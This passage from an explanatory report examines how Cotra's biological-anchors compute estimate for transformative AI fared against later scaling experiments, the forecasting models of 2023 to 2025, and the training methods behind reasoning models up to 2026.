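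Some of the variation between tasks may come from how researchers measure network size. The team found that results for wide and deep networks matched much better when it counted operations per run instead of parameters, and suggested using operations whenever designs differ greatly in how many operations they perform per parameter. If data needs follow operations, Cotra's genome anchor would lose most of the reduction in data needs that comes from its low parameter count.

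The team also extended their fitted law to estimate roughly how much practice an infinitely large network would need compared with a person. In StarPilot, it would still need about 10,000 times as much as a person, who already knows how to recognise objects on a screen. In Dota 2, it would need 100 to 1,000 times as much. On these estimates, a bigger network alone would not bring the 6,500-fold saving in data that Cotra's lifetime anchor requires from a brain-sized network. However, all the agents started from random parameters, and the team expected the gap to be smaller after pretraining.

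### Making feedback late on purpose

To study the horizon on its own, Hilton, Tang and Schulman used digit labelling, a task that stayed the same while the horizon changed. Each digit is unrelated to the one before, and the agent gets its reward immediately, so each reward depends only on the latest answer. The team changed the training algorithm so that each reward also counted as evidence about earlier answers, with a horizon, h, of between 1 and 256 steps. With a long horizon, the algorithm gives many answers credit or blame for rewards they didn't affect.

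This adds noise to the learning signal. The team showed mathematically that the noise has one part that belongs to the task and does not depend on h, and another, caused by misplaced credit, that grows almost in proportion to h. An algorithm can average out noise by using more samples, so the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should be

samples = A + B × h

where A and B are constants that depend on the network and the accuracy. The number of samples agents needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this line closely, though less so for large networks and short horizons. At the very shortest horizons, a slightly longer one even reduced the number, which the team put down to poorly chosen settings.

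Cotra's formula has no fixed part, so making the horizon ten times longer always takes ten times as much data. If there is a fixed part, A, and it is 100 times the data added per step of horizon, B, then going from one step to 100 only doubles the data, but going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 multiplies it by almost ten. At long horizons, the total is about a hundredth of what Cotra's formula would give starting from the same one-step task. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* describes this as both supporting and refining her analysis. The authors did not know how large the fixed part is in realistic tasks.

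The experiment left out the need to explore, which is one of the main reasons long tasks are hard. An agent that guesses digits at random is right about one time in ten, so it gets useful feedback from the start. If it had to label ten digits correctly in a row before getting any reward, random guessing would succeed once in ten billion attempts. Rewards are similarly hard to find in many real tasks, and the agent has to explore to learn what earns them. The paper states that the experiment did not cover exploration, or the easier practice tasks that can make it unnecessary. The longest horizon tested was also only 256 times the shortest, whereas Cotra's horizons range from one second to a billion seconds.

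Later surveys of language-model agents also cast doubt on a simple multiplier. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how a single reward at the end of a task gives less and noisier information about each step as the task gets longer. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that the noise also depends on how the agent's actions are related, what the algorithm compares each reward with, and which sequences of actions the agent tries. It concludes that no multiplier based on the horizon alone holds for every task.

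### Whether forecasters can use the horizon

Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examined whether the horizon of a task predicts how much computation it takes to learn. If it does, learning to run a company, where feedback comes after months or years, could take up to eight orders of magnitude more computation than learning to balance a pole on one's hand. The review found weak theoretical support for the idea when a model is trained directly on the task, but tentatively concluded that nobody can use it in practice to estimate the training requirement.

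One reason was that measurement is difficult, since even OpenAI's researchers had got the exponent for language wrong. The other was that developers can avoid training directly on the final task. They can rely mostly on pretraining, which takes less compute, as Kokotajlo had discussed, or use a curriculum that starts with easy versions of the task and gradually makes them harder. Forecasters who plug in the horizon of the final task will then overestimate the compute needed. The researcher suggested dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon, and adding up the compute for each, but had not tested this.

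A reader commented that the main lesson was uncertainty about α, for which published measurements range from 0.3 to 1.6. By the reader's mental arithmetic, this made the data requirement uncertain by about 15 orders of magnitude. The researcher disagreed, giving more than even odds that α is 1, and thought the horizon multiplier was the hard part. Measuring it would take a great deal of careful experimentation and would work only for existing training methods. Guessing it from the nature of the task would probably give too high a figure, because someone learning to run a company, for example, gets much of the useful feedback in far less than a year.

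The reader got 15 orders of magnitude partly by changing α without refitting K. If K is refitted so that every version of the law matches Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the same range of α leaves the data needed for a brain-sized network uncertain by fewer than five orders of magnitude. The plausible values of H span nine orders of magnitude, so the researcher had good reason to worry more about the horizon. The researcher recommended keeping Cotra's wide spread over short, medium and long horizons while leaning towards the short end.

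Later experiments support the point about curricula. *h1* (2025) trained models on problems of four different lengths and found that a training set of mostly short problems could nearly match an even mixture if training used more computation. Developers can therefore substitute computation for some of the long examples, which are scarce and expensive to collect. Cotra's formula does not allow for this substitution.

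Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, trained language models to complete tasks by calling a series of software tools. Allowing more steps per attempt raised the success rate up to a point, after which extra steps used more computation without raising it further. They got the best results by adjusting the limit during training to just above the length of the model's longer successful attempts. This limit is a number of actions, which is not the same as Cotra's H. Still, the useful length depended on what the model could already do as well as on the task, so a forecaster could not have determined it in advance from the task alone.

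Pretraining also changes how data needs scale with model size. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to improve pretrained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters at mathematics. Given the same number of problems, larger models made fewer errors after training, although the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. In Cotra's formula, a larger network always needs more samples. That may be right for a network trained from scratch, but the relationship is reversed at this later stage of training. The models could also repeat the same problems up to 25 times with no significant loss of performance, but 100 times was too many.

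But more practice does not always bring further improvement. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that performance in this kind of training approaches a ceiling, which researchers can predict from the early part of a run. Most changes to the method affected how fast a model approached the ceiling but hardly moved it. Transfer was also limited. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely helped with programming or science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Developers who rely on cheap pretraining and a little practice may therefore need separate practice for each kind of work, and the formula has no term for the number of kinds of work.

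## Forecasting models of 2023 to 2025 that kept, replaced or dropped the anchors

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 made Cotra's formula harder to trust at the scale of a brain, but they provided no other way to estimate the training requirement. Of the four main forecasting models that appeared between 2023 and 2025, two kept her estimate and changed other parts of the forecast, one calculated a new estimate from the scaling laws of language models, and one extrapolated the abilities of existing AI systems.

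### Cotra's model with other forecasters' inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's model and changed some of its inputs. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and 89 experts answered questions about possible catastrophes. A few questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, and about 30 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left her distribution for the training requirement unchanged.

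| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar (Cotra for 2025, superforecasters for 2024) | 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run (same years) | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the training requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

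(Cotra expected spending to double every two years until 2040 and more slowly afterwards, hence the 2.5 years.)

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. The next table gives the probability that a transformative training run is affordable by each year. The last two columns use the ends of the superforecasters' ranges that give the earliest and latest dates.

| Year | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' medians | Soonest | Latest |
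|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |

Spending on computation was the largest source of the difference, followed by the price of computation. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, though the tournament had asked them only about image classification.

The superforecasters' spending forecast was probably already too low when the tournament closed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, more than their median for the largest run by the end of 2024. Some of their reasons for expecting low spending concerned training methods. In the written rationales that Hadshar reproduces, one team cited DeepMind's Chinchilla result and argued that there was too little text to properly train networks of more than about 100 billion parameters, so developers would build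 smaller ones and use less computation. Another team thought developers might later train many separate parts that work together, which would keep each run small even if total spending rose. The tournament had no question about training methods, but the forecasters' views on them still affected Cotra's model through their spending forecast.

The tournament also had no question about the training requirement. One commenter called the comparison a nice exercise for this reason, and said that replacing Cotra's distribution for the requirement with a more reasonable one, while keeping her other inputs, gives a median of about 2030. Hadshar acknowledges that the model is very sensitive to that distribution. But people who accept Cotra's distribution can't ignore the tournament inputs, which make the forecast forty years later.

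Slower growth also makes each assumption about training matter more. On Cotra's trends, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by two and a half to four years. On the superforecasters' trends, it moves the date by about three and a half years at first, but by about nine years once algorithmic progress reaches Cotra's cap, because only falling prices and rising spending can then close the gap.

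The superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, but Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. Evidently most of them didn't accept her estimate of the computation required, or didn't think being able to afford it would be enough.

### The same requirement, with AI doing some of the research

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which he built for Open Philanthropy in 2023, keeps Cotra's premise that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. Davidson set that amount at 10^36 FLOP, between the medians of Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. With the central values in her formula, 10^36 FLOP corresponds to one learning signal about every two subjective days.

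He replaced the fixed schedule of improvements in algorithms and chips with a model in which they improve faster when people spend more on research, and people spend more as AI becomes more useful. AI also does a growing share of the research. To model this, he needed to know how much AI can do before it can do everything, so he introduced the FLOP gap, the ratio between the computation needed to train AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks and the computation needed to train AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 10,000.

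The evidence for that number again came partly from biology. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a network three times as large needs about ten times as much computation under DeepMind's scaling law. If a chimpanzee could not do even 20% of human work, the gap might be as small as a factor of ten. But AI may become good at some tasks long before others, which would make the gap larger. Davidson expected AI to do well early on tasks that it can learn from frequent feedback or that resemble predicting the next word. He noted that the computation language models seemed to need already varied by about four orders of magnitude across benchmarks, and he expected more variation across real jobs. The horizon therefore affects both the total requirement in his model and the size of the gap below it.

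Davidson thought that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks might speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the time AI took to go from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about two and a half. His central settings gave AGI around 2040, ten years before Cotra's original median, even though his training requirement was about thirty times the median of her medium-horizon anchor. A forecast can therefore move by a decade even if the assumed training requirement stays the same or rises.

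Lowering the requirement in Davidson's model also shortens the climb. He gave the climb a 25% chance of taking less than a year, and would raise that to 40% if the median requirement were 10^31 FLOP, about what Cotra's short-horizon anchor implies. He found it hard to get the model to produce a climb of more than ten years unless AGI required at least 10^38 FLOP, Cotra's long-horizon figure.

### Scaling laws in place of the brain

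Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate the requirement without biology. Their Direct Approach, also from 2023, takes a language model's loss and subtracts the part that no increase in model size or data can remove. The remainder measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real human writing.

Statisticians call this remainder the KL divergence. Suppose a perfect judge, who knows the probability that a person would write each token and the probability that the model would, reads a text to work out which of them wrote it. The KL divergence is the average evidence the judge gains from each token. This evidence adds up, so if the divergence halves, the judge needs twice as much text to reach the same confidence.

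Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* uses this to define k-performance. A model has k-performance if a trained judge can't tell its output from a person's over a text of length k. The forecaster chooses a length at which such work would be transformative, perhaps that of a scientific paper, then uses the scaling law to find how much training makes the remainder small enough. The human slowdown factor adjusts for real judges needing more text than a perfect one.

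Under the corrected version of DeepMind's scaling law, the remainder for a model like Chinchilla is about 0.16, and a perfect judge would reach odds of ten to one after about 15 tokens. For the judge to need 15,000 tokens, the length of a long paper, the remainder would have to be a thousand times smaller. Each tenfold cut takes about 400,000 times as much computation, which gives a rough total of 4 × 10^40 FLOP. If human judges need ten times as much text as a perfect judge, a hundredfold cut is enough, and the total falls to 10^35 FLOP.

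Barnett's central estimate of the training compute required with 2022 algorithms was roughly 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with a hard upper bound of about 10^40. The central range runs from below Cotra's short-horizon median to just above her medium-horizon median, so dropping the brain anchor did not by itself resolve the uncertainty left by the choice of horizon length.

The result also depends heavily on choices that scaling laws cannot provide. A text ten times as long, or a tenfold error in the human slowdown factor, changes the total by a factor of 400,000, whereas a tenfold change in Cotra's horizon changes it only tenfold. *Now this is forecasting* also identifies the slowdown factor and the threshold for calling texts indistinguishable as the inputs that need the most care. Small errors in the fitted scaling law also produce large errors in the total. DeepMind's published fit, the one available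 in 2023, would put the 15,000-token total near 2 × 10^44 FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude higher.

The approach describes training in which a model learns everything by predicting human text, though Barnett did not expect developers to build transformative AI that way. A system can be far better than people at a job and still be easy to tell apart from them, so imitating people perfectly should be harder than doing the job well, and the compute it needs should be an upper limit. Like Karnofsky's latest date, this limit holds only if somebody could carry out the training. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^35 FLOP would need about 6 × 10^17 tokens, which is some 400,000 times as many as Chinchilla used and far more than people have written.

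Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gave a median of 2036 by extrapolating recent trends in spending and algorithms. It presents this result as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its authors' considered view. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeated the tournament exercise and again kept the compute requirement fixed.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
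|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

Growth in spending again made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI had extrapolated growth in spending of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%.

The superforecasters' inputs gave about 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in this one. The two models differ in several ways, so the requirement doesn't account for the whole 25-year gap. When each model used its own, faster trends, the medians were only 14 years apart.

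### GATE's inherited number

Epoch AI went back to Cotra's figure for its next model, *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI and the world economy affect each other. One input is the effective compute at which AI can do every task in the economy. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. The default is 10^36.5 FLOP, which the paper calls a rough central estimate from Cotra's report, and the allowed range is 10^33 to 10^41.

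Between a lower threshold and this requirement, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

share = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here C is effective compute, T is the requirement, C₀ is the threshold, and s is the share of tasks already automated at the start, which GATE puts at 10%. A system halfway between C₀ and T on a logarithmic scale can do 55% of tasks. By default, C₀ is about six orders of magnitude below T and some 60,000 times larger than the largest training run that GATE assumes for the start of 2025. Unlike Cotra's formula, GATE lets developers make up for part of the shortfall in training by using more computation when they run a system, up to the equivalent of about 300 times as much training.

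Raising or lowering T therefore moves everything, including the point at which AI begins to affect the economy. GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 software, but Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, and the paper's explanation of the default mentions no conversion. GATE elsewhere cites algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, 10^36.5 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would be equivalent to about 10^34.5 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, which would make the default a hundred times too high.

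GATE also uses the brain in one argument for the size of its limit on algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimate of a brain's lifetime computation is twelve orders of magnitude below Davidson's requirement, which suggests that learning can take far less computation and that algorithms have plenty of room to improve. GATE describes the limit as highly speculative and allows anything from a 50-fold to a 10^8-fold improvement.

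Even with this high requirement, GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One likely reason is that GATE's investment decisions are made by a planner who maximizes long-run consumption and, by default, knows in advance how much computation full automation takes, something real investors don't know. In an optional setting, the planner starts with several possible relationships between computation and automation and learns which is right as results come in. Investors who are unsure of the requirement may spend less, and this setting is one of the few attempts to model how their uncertainty would affect the date.

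GATE lists limitations that bear directly on training. The model leaves out the supply and quality of data, and it reduces all algorithmic progress to one multiplier, although some improvements help much more at large scales than at small ones. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer who had spent about three hours with the paper and the online version raised other objections. The reviewer thought the model in effect ignored AI that is faster or better than people at research, and called the assumptions behind this fatal. GATE also did not separately model the computation that companies use for experiments, which the reviewer believed was more than they used for training. The preset for the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than the reviewer's own median, and the reviewer could not tell which inputs were responsible, though the high requirement is an obvious candidate.

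Davidson and GATE both took their figures from Cotra's work, so their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent of one another. The compute-based models are much less independent of each other. The report recommends that outsiders stress-test these models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare the models' predictions with what happens.

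### Davidson's model with a lower requirement

In 2025 another forecaster did a sensitivity analysis of that kind on Davidson's model, changing two assumptions separately and then together. The first change replaced Davidson's growth rates for inputs, under which effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, with newer estimates from Epoch AI. These had physical computation growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, or about twelvefold combined. The second change cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, counted with 2022 algorithms.

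| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in inputs | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement moves the date more than the new growth rates do, whichever change is made first. It brings the date forward by about eight years with the old growth rates and by six with the new ones. If growth stayed at twelvefold a year, the cut of 3.7 orders of magnitude would bring the date forward by only three and a half years. But growth in the model slows down, partly because training can never use more than 10% of the world's chips, and a lower requirement lets developers finish before most of the slowdown.

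The forecaster derived the new requirement from what AI could already do, not from a theory of training. In Davidson's central estimates, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. The forecaster assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. On Davidson's curve, AI at 2.5% is about 5.3 orders of magnitude short of full automation, so the requirement is 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

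The 2.5% figure is close to a guess, and the forecaster said it was hard to ground in evidence. In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, models from 2024 completed software and research tasks that took a skilled person about half an hour. On a harder set of research-engineering problems, they scored as well as people who had four hours. Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers suggested that software engineering would drive automation in the short term. None of these findings measure the share of research work, by value, that a company could profitably hand over to AI. The estimate of 10^27 FLOP is also uncertain, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the sizes of their models, so the forecaster inferred them from prices.

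But the percentage affects the result less than the assumed distance between 1% and 100% does. If AI could do 1% of research tasks, the same reasoning gives a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, and if it could do 10%, about 3 × 10^31, which is only one and a half orders of magnitude lower. For a conservative scenario, the forecaster increased the distance from six orders of magnitude to eight, which raised the requirement from 10^33 to 10^35 FLOP. With slower growth as well, this scenario put full automation in the mid-2030s. An aggressive scenario with 10% and a distance of four and a half orders of magnitude put it by the end of 2026.

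That distance comes from Davidson, who estimated it partly from the brains of chimpanzees and humans. The rerun therefore replaced a biological anchor for the total with a partly biological estimate of the remaining distance. It also based its requirement for the whole economy on the share of AI research that models could do. AI research is easier to automate in Davidson's model than most other work, so correcting for this would raise the requirement.

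With Cotra's central values, the lower figure of 2 × 10^32 FLOP corresponds in her formula to one learning signal every 30 subjective seconds, compared with every two days for Davidson's original figure. A smaller network or one that needs less data would explain the lower figure equally well, and the rerun does not distinguish between these explanations. Leaving this open is useful if nobody knows which training method will work, but it is also risky, because the estimate assumes that whatever produced the first 2.5% will keep producing progress for the same amount of compute. The forecaster did not model the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 in any depth, and thought it might make algorithms improve tenfold or more each year.

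### Extrapolating a benchmark

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, went further in December 2025 and dropped the comparison with the brain. Its model still describes progress in terms of effective compute, but the group thought that AI systems' benchmark results had become better evidence of how much effective compute AGI requires. In 2020 there had been few such results to extrapolate. The group still thought that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had made surprisingly good predictions for their time with the older approach.

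As its benchmark, the group chose METR's task time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The model extends the trend in this measure to a horizon that the group thinks would correspond to an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in computation and staff, and for AI's help with AI research. Later stages cover the automation of research judgement and what follows.

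The method depends on a stable relationship between compute and task time horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tested for this relationship within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at about the same rate in both families. If that holds generally, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. But the models within each family differ mainly in size, so the test can't show whether the relationship holds when developers change their training methods.

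The new model still depends on several assumptions about training, even though it has no parameter count or effective horizon length. One is that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland suspected that this was too generous where developers can't rely on synthetic data (data generated by AI systems). Partly for this reason, but mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, he set his own median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's median of late 2030. He gave a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085.

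The slope of the trend depends on the training method too. Task time horizons had grown faster since 2024, and Kokotajlo thought the most plausible reason was that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning. They can increase its share of training quickly only while that share is small. Once it makes up most of the computation, it can grow no faster than the total, so he expected progress to slow towards its earlier rate. Someone who extrapolates the recent slope assumes that this won't happen, or that another new method will take over in time.

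The shape of the trend matters about as much. The group prefers a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would require an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's settings, this curve gives an Automated Coder in 2029. A steady exponential gives 2034, or 2030 if the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, as it had recently. The forecast also depends on how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Kokotajlo was unsure whether that was a month or a hundred years.

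These choices are about as hard to justify as the ones Cotra faced, but they move the date by less, because the trend starts from existing systems and has a shorter distance to cover. On median settings, the group's revised model put a similar coding milestone about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. Revised settings, mostly for the horizon trend, accounted for about one of those years. The rest came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before automation, counting the computation that experiments need, and expecting slower growth in computation and staff.

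Kokotajlo took seriously two possible limits of current methods, that AI systems do not keep learning on the job as people do and that they need far more data. He thought developers might not have to solve either problem before AI could do nearly all of AI research. They could train much larger versions of existing systems in a far greater variety of reinforcement-learning environments, many with tasks orders of magnitude longer than before, and let them learn from the combined experience of every copy in use. This argument depends on how much long-horizon training developers will need and can afford, which Cotra had tried to estimate in 2020.

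## How leading models were actually trained, 2024 to 2026

By late 2026, developers had trained several generations of models that can finish tasks lasting a working day or more. Their methods can be compared with those Cotra listed in 2020 for training a model to do long tasks without waiting for long-term results.

### Cotra's shortcuts in use

Imitation was on Cotra's list, and training for all leading language models now starts with it. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate ordinary text, some of which took months to plan, and in fine-tuning it learns to imitate worked examples. In both cases the model gets feedback on every token, however long the original work took.

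Human feedback became standard soon after 2020. Cotra had pointed out that it would be especially powerful if predicting which outputs people would approve of took a much smaller network than producing those outputs. Developers could then train a small reward model on a small number of human ratings and use it many times while training the large model. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a network of 175 billion.

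Today's reasoning models chain short steps of reasoning together, as Cotra had suggested. She expected developers to then train the network to reach the conclusion directly, but reasoning models still write out the steps each time.

Developers also hoped that skills learned on short tasks would extend to long ones. They clearly rely on this, but outsiders can't easily measure how far the skills extend, because developers seldom publish how long their training tasks are.

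The last item was that long-term behaviour might need very few examples. Cotra imagined an agent with a complicated body that earns a reward only after walking left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk takes many samples with quick feedback, while "keep going left" is simple enough to learn from a few slow ones. With N quick samples and M slow ones, the average horizon is

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

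which stays close to one step if N is large enough. Current training looks a lot like this example.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of how it trained a similar model, R1. To train such a model, developers start with a pretrained model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, reasoning at length before it answers. A program scores the answers, and training makes every token in the better-than-average attempts more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely.

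A model can learn to reason without being shown how. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, and its score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 16% to 71%. During this training, its reasoning grew longer and it began to check its own work.

Cotra had described something close to this in 2020, when she suggested improving code-writing models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based partly on whether the code ran without errors and passed its tests. She classed this as short-horizon training for routine coding, and did not foresee how well the same method would work on difficult tasks.

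Developers can also reward intermediate steps. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) explains that a single reward for the final outcome takes little computation but gives a weak signal, while a second model that scores each step gives more frequent feedback but takes computation to run. Shortening the horizon this way therefore requires extra computation, which Cotra's formula leaves out.

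### The share of training spent on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning at first used very little computation compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of the computation used for its pretraining. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was spending more than 10% of its pretraining cost on later training. xAI's chart at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish such figures, so the ratio for the best models of 2026 is uncertain.

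Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has probably kept rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with total compute. The best amount of pretraining text stays close to DeepMind's 2022 rule. The paper also finds that a model with a lower pretraining loss earns higher rewards from the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that a model pretrained on more text improves faster.

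Even when reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training, it hardly changes the average horizon as Cotra defined it. If a developer uses equal numbers of tokens for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and each reinforcement-learning attempt is 10,000 tokens long with one reward at the end, pretraining gives 10,000 signals for every one from reinforcement learning. The average is then two tokens per signal instead of one. If reinforcement learning used nine times as many tokens as pretraining, the average would be ten tokens, or about two subjective seconds, which is at the very bottom of Cotra's short-horizon band.

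If the stages are treated separately, however, the reinforcement-learning stage can have a horizon in Cotra's short or medium band. People read four or five tokens a second, so an attempt of 1,000 tokens lasts about four subjective minutes and one of a million tokens lasts about two and a half subjective days. The total compute stays manageable because developers need far fewer of these attempts than her scaling law would require to train a network from scratch.

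### How much a model learns per FLOP

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the sparse feedback in reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

The reasoning is simple. At the losses DeepMind measured in 2022, each token of text carries about three bits of information that the model had not predicted. An attempt marked only right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the mark carries

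−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. That comes to one bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 when p is 1%. A developer therefore wants problems the model solves about half the time, and as the model improves these tend to get longer. At 10,000 tokens an attempt, the mark gives about 30,000 times less information per token than text.

Bits are a crude measure of learning, though. Many of the bits in ordinary text only reflect which of two synonyms a writer chose, and a developer would find one bit about whether a program works more useful than thousands of those. R1-Zero's large gain from under 4% more computation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the signal is nearly useless. Even a large penalty wouldn't make returns diminish faster unless it grew during training, as it may when tasks get longer.

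Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines the returns using OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. Developers typically had to use 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Other researchers had estimated that a 100-fold increase in pretraining computation, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in computation per answer. Together, these figures imply that matching such a step with reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much reinforcement learning computation.

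Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. Raising spending on it from 1% to 100% of pretraining spending is a 100-fold increase, but it only about doubles the total cost of training. The next 100-fold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Epoch AI agreed with much of Ord's analysis but replied that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The lack of data seems the more serious problem for a forecaster, since Ord's ratio comes from a few charts by a single company. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also found that a method can outperform another at low compute and do worse at high compute, so the ratio may not hold when training methods next change.

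In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Some forecasters had expected the sudden growth in reinforcement learning to produce a leap in programming ability.

### Why run-time computation doesn't fit the formula

Cotra's formula estimates the compute needed to train a model that does a fixed amount of computation per subjective second, and it treats the model's ability as settled once training ends. A reasoning model's ability also depends on how much it writes before answering. The same trained network can write 100 tokens or 100,000, and it solves harder problems when it writes more. A given ability therefore has no single training requirement, because a developer who trains a model less can make up some of the difference by running it for longer.

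*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when it has to answer without writing any reasoning, succeeds half the time on problems that probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. With reasoning and tools, it manages software tasks that take about a working week. The ratio between the two figures is around 100, but they come from different sets of problems, so it is only a rough indication of how much running the model for longer helps. The shorter figure is also surprising, because data up to April 2026 had led the same researchers to expect about 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

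Among the successors to Cotra's model, only GATE explicitly includes the trade-off between training and run-time computation. That trade-off is limited because a company pays for training once but pays for run-time computation with every answer. Spending $10,000 on a single answer makes sense for an important proof but not for an insurance claim. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense would have to do an enormous amount of ordinary work, so its running cost can't be too far above a human worker's wage.

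Run-time computation is also used to produce training data. In reinforcement learning, the model reasons at run time in every attempt, and developers keep the successful attempts as examples for the next model to imitate. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 such examples for R1. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

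### How large the models are

Most leading models are now mixtures of experts, the design Cotra mentioned in 2020 as an exception to her rule for parameters. These networks contain many alternative blocks and use only a few for each token. One example with published details is DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

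| | Cotra's central values | DeepSeek-V3 | Cotra's value is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 3 × 10^14 | 6.7 × 10^11 | 450 times |
| Parameters used per token | 3 × 10^14 | 3.7 × 10^10 | 8,000 times |
| FLOP per subjective second | 10^16 | 3 × 10^11 | 30,000 times |
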